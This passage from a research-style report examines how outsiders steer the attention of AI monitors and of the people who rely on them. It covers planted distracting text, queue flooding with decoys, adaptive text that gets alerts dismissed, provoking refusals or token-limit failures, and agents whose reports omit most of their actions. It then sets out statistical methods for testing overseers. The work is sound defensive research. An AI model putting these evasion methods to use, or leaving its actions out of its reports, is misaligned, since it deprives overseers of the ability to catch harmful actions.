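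Splitting can also separate facts that matter only together. An agent might read a password file in one part of a record and send a message to a stranger in another, and neither part would look serious alone. A program could keep a list of all the agent's actions and attach it to every part.

The alternative is to select the relevant text, as AgentWatcher does. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what AI judges saw on seven benchmarks and found that showing them about a tenth of the source gave almost all the benefit of showing them the whole source. What the judges saw mattered more than which of three judges they used. But when a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints, the answers ended up worse than the originals on two kinds of task. An outsider may also write text that is likely to be selected,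 which makes it harder to choose the right tenth.

### False claims without instructions

Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that an attacker doesn't need to plant instructions. A false, biased or incomplete account can lead a model to the wrong conclusion while it does exactly what its user asked. For instance, a seller who falsely promises a refund can win a sale from an agent looking for the lowest price. A detector that looks for commands won't find any in such content, and a false claim can be worded exactly like a true one.

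Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check facts as journalists do. An agent would choose which claims to check, search for evidence, assess the sources, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user.

Schlichtkrull tested this idea by having 19 models decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for a user, a task close to an overseer's work. The 60 documents were invented and covered subjects such as charity, finance and health. Without help, the models included 89% of them on average. Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

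| Misleading documents included | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |

The results show that models can use good corrections, but not that an automated system can supply them. Schlichtkrull wrote every refutation and warning for the test, and each one was correct. All the documents were misleading, so a model that excluded every document with a warning would have scored perfectly.

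Real fact-checking is much less reliable. Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated systems judged 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Suppose a system refutes 62% of false documents and finds nothing on the rest. GPT-4.1 would then include 45% of the refuted documents and 90% of the others, or about 62% of all the false documents, compared with 45% in the test. A system that also wrongly refuted true documents would do further harm.

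Each check also adds searches and model calls, so Schlichtkrull suggests reserving checks for the claims that matter most. A check's result depends on its sources, which an attacker may be able to fill with false evidence. New claims and private ones may have no independent source. An overseer can't search the web to find out whether a programming team agreed to a change last week, but it could consult the team's own approval records if outsiders can't edit them.

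Fact-checking doesn't help when the distracting claim is true. If the contractor's invoice really is unpaid, a checker would confirm the complaint and give the monitor even more reason to put it first. The monitor needs to establish whether the invoice has anything to do with what the agent did, and asking a narrow question can settle that with less work than a search.

### Manipulation as evidence

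An attempt to influence an overseer can give the attacker away. When the planted note was on the worse answer, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, probably because it treated the note as a sign that something was wrong. But Subramanian never put the note on the better answer, so a judge that always rejected the answer with the note would have scored 100%.

How much such text reveals depends on how often it appears in harmless material:

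odds of harm after seeing the text = odds before × (share of harmful items with such text / share of harmless items with it)

Suppose 1% of software packages are malicious, and text aimed at AI reviewers appears in 5% of the malicious packages and one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. Finding such text raises the probability that a package is malicious from 1% to about 83%. Now suppose anybody can attach comments to a package, and pranksters or rivals have put such text on one in 200 harmless packages. Finding it then raises the probability only to about 9%.

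An overseer that finds planted text needs to know who could have written it. A command hidden in a package's own code is strong evidence against the package's publisher. In a shared document, however, a contractor could write a clumsy order to the overseer under a competitor's name to get the competitor blamed. If the overseer can't determine from the text's provenance who wrote it, it should report the text as a separate finding and judge everyone's actions on other evidence.

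Automatic blocking gives outsiders another way to interfere. If any suspicious passage stops the agent, a contractor can halt the monthly repair schedule by planting one sentence. Sending every such passage to a person avoids that, but the contractor can then plant enough of them to fill the person's day. To limit both problems, the operator can remove the passage, let low-risk work continue and group repeated copies into one alert.

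### Handling a missing verdict

An overseer that refuses or returns a malformed answer hasn't cleared the item, and JFrog's tests suggest that planted text can cause refusals. In Wang and colleagues' tests on long documents, half of the attacks similarly aimed to make the model deny the user access or pretend that a system had failed.

Missing verdicts also occur without an attack. In one of Subramanian's experiments, 221 of Haiku's 4,800 answers (4.6%) were unreadable. Two decision models had a limit of 32,000 tokens and rejected most of the longest inputs. An outsider who knows of such a limit could exceed it on purpose.

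Resending a failed request helps show whether the failure was random. If 4.6% of answers fail at random and independently, only about one item in 10,000 will fail three times in a row. An item that does so probably contains something that triggers the failure, so retrying the same text with the same model is unlikely to help.

As with refused malware files, the program should hold such an item for a different kind of check. A model with other safeguards could read it, the same model could read it in shorter parts or, for a risky action, a person could review it. The program should also record who supplied the text, because repeated failures on one contributor's submissions may reveal an attack that a single failure would not.

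## What happens to the people who rely on the overseer?

People who rely on an overseer rarely read the full record of what an agent did. They see a summary of the run, an alert about one action, or a queue with the most suspicious actions at the top. An outsider can therefore hide a harmful action by giving people something else to read first, even if the overseer's assessment of the harmful action stays the same.

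### A queue with twenty places

Suppose an overseer scores 2,000 actions a day and people read the 20 with the highest scores. Four of the actions are harmful. They rank 5th, 9th, 14th and 18th, so people read them all. An outsider then plants alarming text that lifts 10 harmless actions from far down the list to the top. The harmful actions drop to 15th, 19th, 24th and 28th, and people read only two of them. If the text lifts 16 or more harmless actions, all four harmful ones fall below 20th and nobody reads them.

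The scores of the four harmful actions haven't changed, so a paired test on them would show no difference. The AUC falls only from 0.995 to 0.980, because each harmful action still outranks almost all of the 1,996 harmless ones. But the share of harmful actions that people read falls from 100% to zero.

If people instead read everything above a threshold, the planted text makes the queue longer. A team with two hours to read 20 items has six minutes for each, but with 30 extra items it has less than two and a half.

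Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated this competition in the security monitoring of a large company. No human analysts took part, so Canale represented their limited time by counting the attacks that a system finds before it exceeds ten false alarms a day. When the simulated company's staff and traffic grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one system found within that limit fell from 62% to 32%. The extra activity was ordinary, but planted items would compete for analysts' time in the same way.

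Companies can shorten the queue of alerts by having a language model dismiss false alarms. In one of Canale's simulations, earlier stages had detected 39 attacks before a model reviewed the alerts.

| | False alarms a day | Detected attacks left in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite, allowed to dismiss only lower-risk alerts, with high confidence | 7.3 | 28 |
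| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |

When either model worked freely, the share of alerts that were justified rose from 57% to 88%, but analysts no longer saw 12 to 17 attacks. They could easily mistake this for a clear improvement.

Those losses occurred without any planted text. When Canale added text to fields an attacker could write in, direct instructions did almost nothing, but an attacker that revised its text after each verdict did much better. Flash-Lite had already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without added text. The attacker got it to dismiss 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded with 17% on the first attempt and gained nothing from three more. The successful texts gave the activity a reassuring and plausible business reason.

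### Approving without looking

A person may still approve a dangerous action that reaches them. In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and approve or refuse an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

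The testers added little to the classifier's protection. They caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands. Some of the commands that the classifier missed may have been hard for anyone to recognise.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue may explain the decline, but if careless testers click faster and reach 50 prompts more often, part of the decline comes from their making up a larger share of the later group.

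Anthropic makes the product that came out ahead, and the setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. People might take more care with their own files. However, Anthropic's figures from real use also suggest little scrutiny, since users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do engage with some decisions, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

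The study measured inattention, and no outsider tried to steer the testers. But an operator may rely on a person to catch what the overseer misses, and an outsider who can trigger more prompts or alerts may make that person less attentive.

Some people stop checking what the agent does altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, more attention wouldn't have helped much because the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, it might name a script without showing its contents.

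People who are careful in one kind of review aren't always careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against interpreting repeated approval as trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

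Security teams have a similar problem with alerts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 industry report in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. An attacker who triggers more alerts adds to a backlog that teams already cannot clear. The idea is older than AI overseers. *RADAMS* (2021) proposes a way to manage analysts' attention during such attacks, which it calls informational denial of service.

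*Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a controlled experiment in which 51 people each sorted 50 security alerts. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. A similar experiment could test deliberate flooding if an attacker chose the false alarms. Deliberate flooding might do more harm than ordinary noise, because the attacker could pick alarms that take a long time to dismiss.

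### Attacks aimed at the supervisor

In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind group attacks on AI agents through online content into six classes. Five target an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, or the interaction between agents. The sixth, human-in-the-loop traps, uses the agent to attack the person supervising it.

They mostly make predictions about this class. They expect attackers to make agents produce output that wears reviewers down, or harmless-looking technical summaries that a non-expert would approve. They also expect attackers to exploit automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They cite other researchers' argument that attackers could make an agent insert phishing links in its answers.

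Their one documented case comes from an incident report about hidden text on web pages. The text made AI summarising tools present ransomware-installing commands as steps for fixing a problem. The report establishes what the tools wrote, but the claim that users would probably follow the steps is still a prediction.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself describes the sixth class as largely unexplored. That class also doesn't quite cover the contractor's complaint in the folder case, because the complaint distracts the manager without taking control of any agent.

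*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from the month before, provides some of the missing evidence about people. In it, 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate, and a hidden note in a CV changed how an agent ranked the applicants. Each person did three tasks and saw one of three kinds of warning.

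Of the people who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed something unusual or weren't sure. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25%. Fewer could say what was wrong, at 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. The alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. For web searches, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% to 50%, but for email it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

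These figures probably overstate how well the alert works. It appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, which assumes a working detector, and every task contained an attack, so there is no false positive rate. The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent. Its description of the design gives about 100 people per warning, but its results give 183, 60 and 60. With groups of 60, the difference between the reminder and the alert is three people.

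Many people who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward, and some said the warnings made the system seem safer. Knowing that an overseer is watching could likewise make a manager trust the agent more.

### Summaries that leave things out

Any summary omits most of what happened, even without an attack. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their action logs in a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven and were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction.

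Leaving out an action isn't necessarily a fault, since nobody needs a list of every file an agent opened. These were also agents' accounts of their own work, whereas an overseer has been told to look for trouble. But the low coverage makes a harmful omission hard to spot, because a manager used to short reports has no reason to wonder why one doesn't mention the folder.

A summary can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each on how to present an agent's work. People who mistakenly accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, and displays that emphasised the process made this worse. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People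 found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. However, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a programming agent. They often felt sure of work that contained hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

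In both studies the errors were accidental. An outsider who can shape a summary could deliberately make the process look reasonable, and these results suggest that many readers would accept it.

### Who gets a place in the queue?

An operator can protect the queue by limiting how many places one source can fill, reserving places for certain kinds of action, or choosing some items at random. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, with 20 places and four harmful actions. It shows the average number of harmful actions that people read when nobody interferes, when one outsider's text lifts 30 harmless actions, and when the text comes from ten accounts that lift three each.

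| How the 20 places are filled | No planted text | 30 lifted, one account | 30 lifted, ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest scores, at most three per source | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 15 highest scores, 5 at random from all other actions | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 15 highest scores, 5 at random from 100 actions that share files or send data | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 15 highest scores, 5 from ten actions that match a narrow rule | 3.7 | 2 | 2 |

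The last two rows assume that all four harmful actions are in the smaller group, that the lifted actions are not, and that people don't read the same action twice.

A limit on items per source works well against an outsider with one account but not against one with ten, so it suits a company's list of contractors better than an open social network. The program has to count items by who wrote the text that the agent read, which requires a record of where that text came from. Counting by agent would miss the attack if many agents read the same planted document. The limit can also remove a harmful action from the queue if the text that caused it also raises three decoys above it. Grouping a source's items into one entry that lists every type of action is safer than dropping the extras.

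No text can influence which actions a random check selects. But people who check five of 2,000 actions at random have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the four harmful ones. Drawing the five from the 100 actions that share files or send data raises the chance to 19% a day. If four new harmful actions occur every day, people have about a 65% chance of finding at least one within a five-day week. Random checks are therefore better at revealing a recurring problem than at stopping a particular action.

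Conklin and colleagues propose random checks for submarine crews who monitor their vessel's computer network. Their system would save every alert it handled without a person, so that somebody could audit the decision later, and would regularly make the crew review a sample. They hope this would also keep the crew from approving everything out of habit. They haven't tested it, and Anthropic's results give some reason for doubt, since most items in a random sample are harmless and reviewing them may itself become routine.

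Reserved places do best in the table because the rule picks out only ten actions. Their drawback is that on quiet days, the harmful action in 18th place no longer ranks high enough to be read on its score alone, so people read it only if it gets a reserved place. An outsider who knows the rule can also choose decoys that match it. If all 30 lifted actions matched the rule, people would read an average of 0.8 harmful actions instead of 2.

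Canale's simulations come closest to testing reserved places. In the version Canale recommends, fixed rules calculate each alert's risk, and the most serious alerts go to analysts regardless of the language model's verdict. The system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts this way. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and missed none, while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An attacker that adapted its text to the model's verdicts targeted seven of the 25 and failed to hide any, because each attack had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

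The model lost four attacks in three new simulations, but the rules are a bigger weakness, because a reserved place protects an action only if a rule recognises it. The system detected 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 17% of other kinds.

### Links back to the evidence

A person who is shown the right action still needs help judging it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless the reader knows what came before. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the detailed invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. This request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

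Eighty volunteers each judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones, using one of four displays. The fullest display quoted the user's original restriction, summarized the combined effect of the agent's steps in a sentence or two, and linked that summary to the recorded events. It contained the same facts as the full log.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
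|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved slightly fewer safe requests as the displays improved, but they became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. *d*′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the linked summary, counting a refusal as an alarm. Most of the gain came from having more information. After adjustment, the linked summary's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half of the requests were unsafe and the sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep following the links after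 a hundred harmless requests.

How the system produces the summary matters as much as its layout. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a program records what the agent did and which files it used, without relying on the agent's description. Planted text can mislead the agent, but it can't make the program misreport what the agent did. In the folder case, a summary like this would show the manager's request for a schedule beside the fact that the agent had opened a folder containing tenants' details to anyone with the link, and the invoice complaint would have no obvious place in it.

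A monitor still has to find the dangerous connection. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the same rate applied to the volunteers' requests, and people approved every violation the monitor missed, they would stop about 68% of unsafe requests, the same as with the full log. People would probably catch some of the missed violations, but only if they still read the restriction and the history on the screen.

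## How should an overseer be tested for attention steering?

A paired test compares an overseer's responses to the same action with and without planted content. One changed verdict is weak evidence of steering because harmless text or chance can also change a verdict, so the test has to measure both of those effects too.

### A paired test, step by step

In the folder case, the tester starts with a recording of a run in which the agent opened the folder. Running the agent again would be a mistake, because it might act differently after reading different text. The tester then prepares three versions of the record:

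1. one with no added text
2. one with the contractor's complaint in the shared document
3. one with a neutral passage of the same length in the same place, such as a note about parking

Everything else stays the same, including the agent's own messages. If the agent mentioned the complaint in the recording, the tester needs a different recording, because removing the passage would still leave the agent's mention of it.

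The tester prepares the same three versions of some harmless runs, such as one in which the agent wrote the schedule and left the folder alone. The overseer then reads every version several times. The tester should also check that the added text reached the overseer, since the surrounding program may have cut it.

The neutral passage separates the effect of what the complaint says from the effect of having more to read. Suppose the overseer flags 80% of the harmful runs with no added text, 74% with the neutral parking note and 60% with the complaint. Having more to read then accounts for 6 of the 20 percentage points lost, and the complaint's content accounts for the other 14. A dilution attack can itself consist of harmless text, though, so its effect should be measured against the result with no added text.

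A test needs harmless items as well as harmful ones, as the guardrail study by She and colleagues shows. Adding Wikipedia articles made guardrails miss more harmful requests. The articles also changed about 14% of verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, and two thirds of those changes corrected a mistake. So the articles pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request was harmful. Testing only one kind of request would have hidden this, showing mostly damage for harmful requests or mostly improvement for harmless ones.

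Some items should also have a version in which the verdict ought to change, because an overseer could look steady in a test of planted content just by missing real differences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an AI judge on 493 pairs of responses, one written to meet a requirement and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict changed correctly in 37.7% of the pairs, failed to change in 39.6%, and changed the wrong way in about 23%.

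### What to record

The tester should record the overseer's scores as well as its verdicts, because planted text can lower a score without changing the verdict. If the overseer flags runs that score 7 or higher and planted text lowers a run's score from 10 to 7, the run is still flagged, but a slightly stronger attack might avoid the flag.

Planted content can also push a harmful action down the queue without changing its score. To measure this, the tester has to give the overseer a whole day's queue with and without the planted content, then count how many harmful actions stay high enough for people to read.

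The tester should also record what evidence the overseer cites and where in the report it appears, because the report on the folder would look like a success if judged only by its verdict.

A test should count missing answers separately. When She and colleagues set one guardrail, GPT-oss-20B, to reason at greater length, it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. Leaving it out of that comparison was reasonable for comparing verdicts, but an operator would need to know whether planted content makes missing answers more common.

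### Twelve flips one way, fifteen the other

In the author-name experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 of the 435 vulnerable functions only when they carried the expert's name and 15 only when they carried the beginner's. The total number of misses differed by three between the two names, although 27 verdicts changed.

McNemar's test checks whether such changes lean in one direction. It ignores the functions whose verdict stayed the same and treats each change, or flip, as a coin toss. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other,

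*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≤ the smaller of *b* and *c*)

where *X* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. When *b* and *c* are equal, *p* is 1.

For Claude's split of 12 and 15, *p* is about 0.70, so chance alone would often produce a split at least this uneven. GPT-5.2 caught 23 functions only under the expert's name and five only under the beginner's. Here *p* is about 0.0009, which is strong evidence of a net shift.

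Even that result is less certain than it looks. When Shahriar and colleagues repeated the experiment three times on 180 of the vulnerable functions, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's gap included zero. At the least random setting, the gap reversed. These findings are a reason to repeat the full test, though three runs on fewer than half the functions can't overturn the first result.

The test also needs enough items. Six flips, all in the same direction, are the fewest that can give a *p* below 0.05. If planted content hides 5% of harmful items and no verdicts flip at random, the test needs about 160 harmful items for an 80% chance of at least six flips. It needs more items if some verdicts do flip at random.

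### Cancelling effects or noise?

McNemar's test detects only a net shift, so it can't show whether Claude's 27 flips came from the names having opposite effects on different functions or from random variation. If Claude was unsure about 54 functions and flagged each of them half the time, two runs with identical wording would differ on an average of 27 functions.

Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. Suppose an overseer flags an item with probability *p* without the planted content and *q* with it. The chance that two runs disagree is

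between versions: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

within a version, averaged over the two: *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)². This is zero if the planted content has no effect on the item and positive if it has an effect in either direction, so opposite effects can't cancel out.

| | Flagged without planted content | Flagged with it | Disagreement between versions | Disagreement within a version | Excess |
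|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline item, no effect | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Content hides the item | 90% | 30% | 66% | 30% | 36 points |
| Content exposes the item | 30% | 90% | 66% | 30% | 36 points |

Average recall over the last two items is 60% both with and without the planted content, so measuring recall alone would show no effect.

Claude's verdict flipped between versions on 27 functions, or 6.2%. If runs with the same name also disagreed on 6.2% of functions, noise would explain all the flips. If they disagreed on only 2%, the excess would be equivalent to completely reversing the verdict on about 18 functions. Shahriar and colleagues report that totals varied by about 3 points between runs, but individual verdicts can change even when the total stays steady.

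The tester can shuffle each item's runs between the two versions many times, recalculating the excess each time, to see how large it could be by chance.

Repeating runs also makes small net effects easier to find. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a test result into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + variance between runs of the same item

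Averaging repeated runs reduces only the second part, but Wang found that this part was usually the larger one when comparing two models on the same questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, an analysis that ignored that both models had answered the same questions typically needed a difference of about 11 points for statistical significance. Pairing the answers lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

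Running an overseer at its least random setting is a poor substitute for repeating the test. The setting makes the overseer give nearly the same answer each time it reads the same text, but planted content changes the text, and new wording can flip a borderline verdict regardless of its meaning. Testing with several neutral passages would show how often this happens.

### Traps for agents that investigate

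A model's verdict reveals little about what the model looked at before reaching it. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly by putting traps in security tasks. In each task, an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a website to recover a secret string. The traps were false leads in the website's pages, such as decoy administration pages, tempting file names and false confirmations of success. Some worked as instructions and others only as false evidence. The weakness, the intended solution and the secret string's format were the same with and without a trap.

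Six models first tried 11 tasks without traps and succeeded in 41% of 330 runs. The researchers then added 14 traps, one at a time, for the three strongest of the models they ran on their own machines. They reported results for the five tasks that the models had solved most often, because a trap has no visible effect if the model would have failed the task anyway.

The traps hurt some models' performance much more than others'. Gemma-4 31B kept nearly all its successes, while GPT-OSS 120B typically lost between half and two thirds of its successes to the most harmful kinds of trap. GPT-5 also solved fewer tasks, though the researchers tested it only on the five traps that had hurt the other models most.

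Even successful agents typically took about 20 more turns. In one case, Gemma still solved the task in all five runs but needed about 49 turns instead of 10. A test that recorded only success would have missed the extra turns.

The researchers also recorded whether the agent visited a decoy.

| | Solved without traps | Trapped runs that visited a decoy | Solved after visiting | Solved without visiting |
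|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 22 of 25 | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 24 of 25 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 25 | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often but recovered, whereas GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about four for the other models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that moving on from a decoy matters more than avoiding it. The figures fit that conclusion, but an agent that is already stuck may be more likely to try a decoy, so the visits may not have caused all the extra failures.

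The experiment did not test neutral text for comparison, so some of the effect could come from the model having more to read. Golinelli and colleagues expect this contribution to be small because the traps were short. They ran each combination only five times and did no significance tests. A model that solves a task in three of five runs could have a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, so the overall patterns are more reliable than the results for single traps.

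These agents were solving tasks, not reviewing someone else's actions, so the results don't measure how often an overseer's verdict would change. But the method would suit an overseer that can look things up before it decides. Logging which files it opens, with and without planted content, would show whether the content leads it to the wrong ones.

### What the misuse benchmark covers

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 compares 17 monitor set-ups using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In others, the agent encounters a prompt injection in a tool result. The benchmark also includes harmless runs and runs in which the agent refuses.

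Its main addition is a measure of timing. Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each harmful run, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside that window. On the split requests, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of harmful runs while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of harmful runs. Most of the mistimed flags came too early. Tests of attention steering could use the same measure, since planted content might delay a flag until it is too late to stop the action.

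In some runs, the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. These runs show how monitors react to alarming text when the agent does nothing wrong. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs with most of the models tested.

Pramod and colleagues also found that the choice of threshold can make a monitor look better than it is. Their main results use the threshold that scored best on the test runs. When they chose it on separate runs instead, the share of timely flags on the split requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one model. A tester should likewise set an overseer's threshold before seeing how it handles planted content.

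As noted in the first section, the benchmark doesn't measure attention steering, because the agent's actions also differ between the harmful and harmless runs. A tester could adapt it by adding passages to the tool results while leaving the agents' actions unchanged. One model wrote all the agents' new messages and simulated the new tool results. The attacks are also fixed, and Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score isn't evidence that an overseer can withstand a deliberate adversary.

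### Seven hundred and twenty runs without a success

In the August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic reported a test it had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

Zero successes don't imply a success rate of zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate *r* comes from

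(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack on the same task, so a model that resists once will probably resist again. If only the scenarios are independent, *n* is 72 and the bound is about 4%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test.

The result is also weak evidence about auto mode's classifier. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that figure covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger evidence about an overseer. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which suggests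 the reviewer stopped most of the attacks that got past the model.

Trajectory Labs counted harmful actions, such as leaking data or committing fraud. That is the right measure for prompt injection but not for attention steering, which can change an overseer's explanation or score without causing a harmful action.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in that test had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models or the classifier under test. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a failure of auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found outside that test set.

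A large number of failed attacks doesn't solve this problem. In a public challenge, people made 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an AI assistant by email. All of them failed, but they tested only the attacks those people thought to try. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, warns that somebody with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the upper bound for 720 independent runs, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, as happened on a small scale in AgentWatcher's adaptive tests.

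In an adaptive test of attention steering, the attacker revises the planted text to change the overseer's output, while the action under review stays the same. The tester should decide in advance where the attacker can write, how much they can write, how many attempts they get and what they learn after each one. A real outsider might learn only whether a package stayed online. Also showing the test attacker the overseer's scores and explanations makes the test harder for the overseer to pass, and accounts for outsiders who can practise on a copy of the same model.

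An adaptive search can also make useless text look effective. Suppose an overseer flags a harmful item 90% of the time and an attacker tries 20 passages, once each, that have no effect. There is about an 88% chance that the overseer misses the item at least once, and the attacker would credit whichever passage was there at the time. The tester should therefore retest that passage in fresh runs, on the same item and on new ones.

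A useful comparison is an attacker who submits the same item 20 times without planted content. If that attacker succeeds as often as one who uses planted content, the problem is the overseer's inconsistency, and removing planted text won't fix it. The operator could instead limit resubmissions or keep any earlier alarm active until somebody has checked the item.
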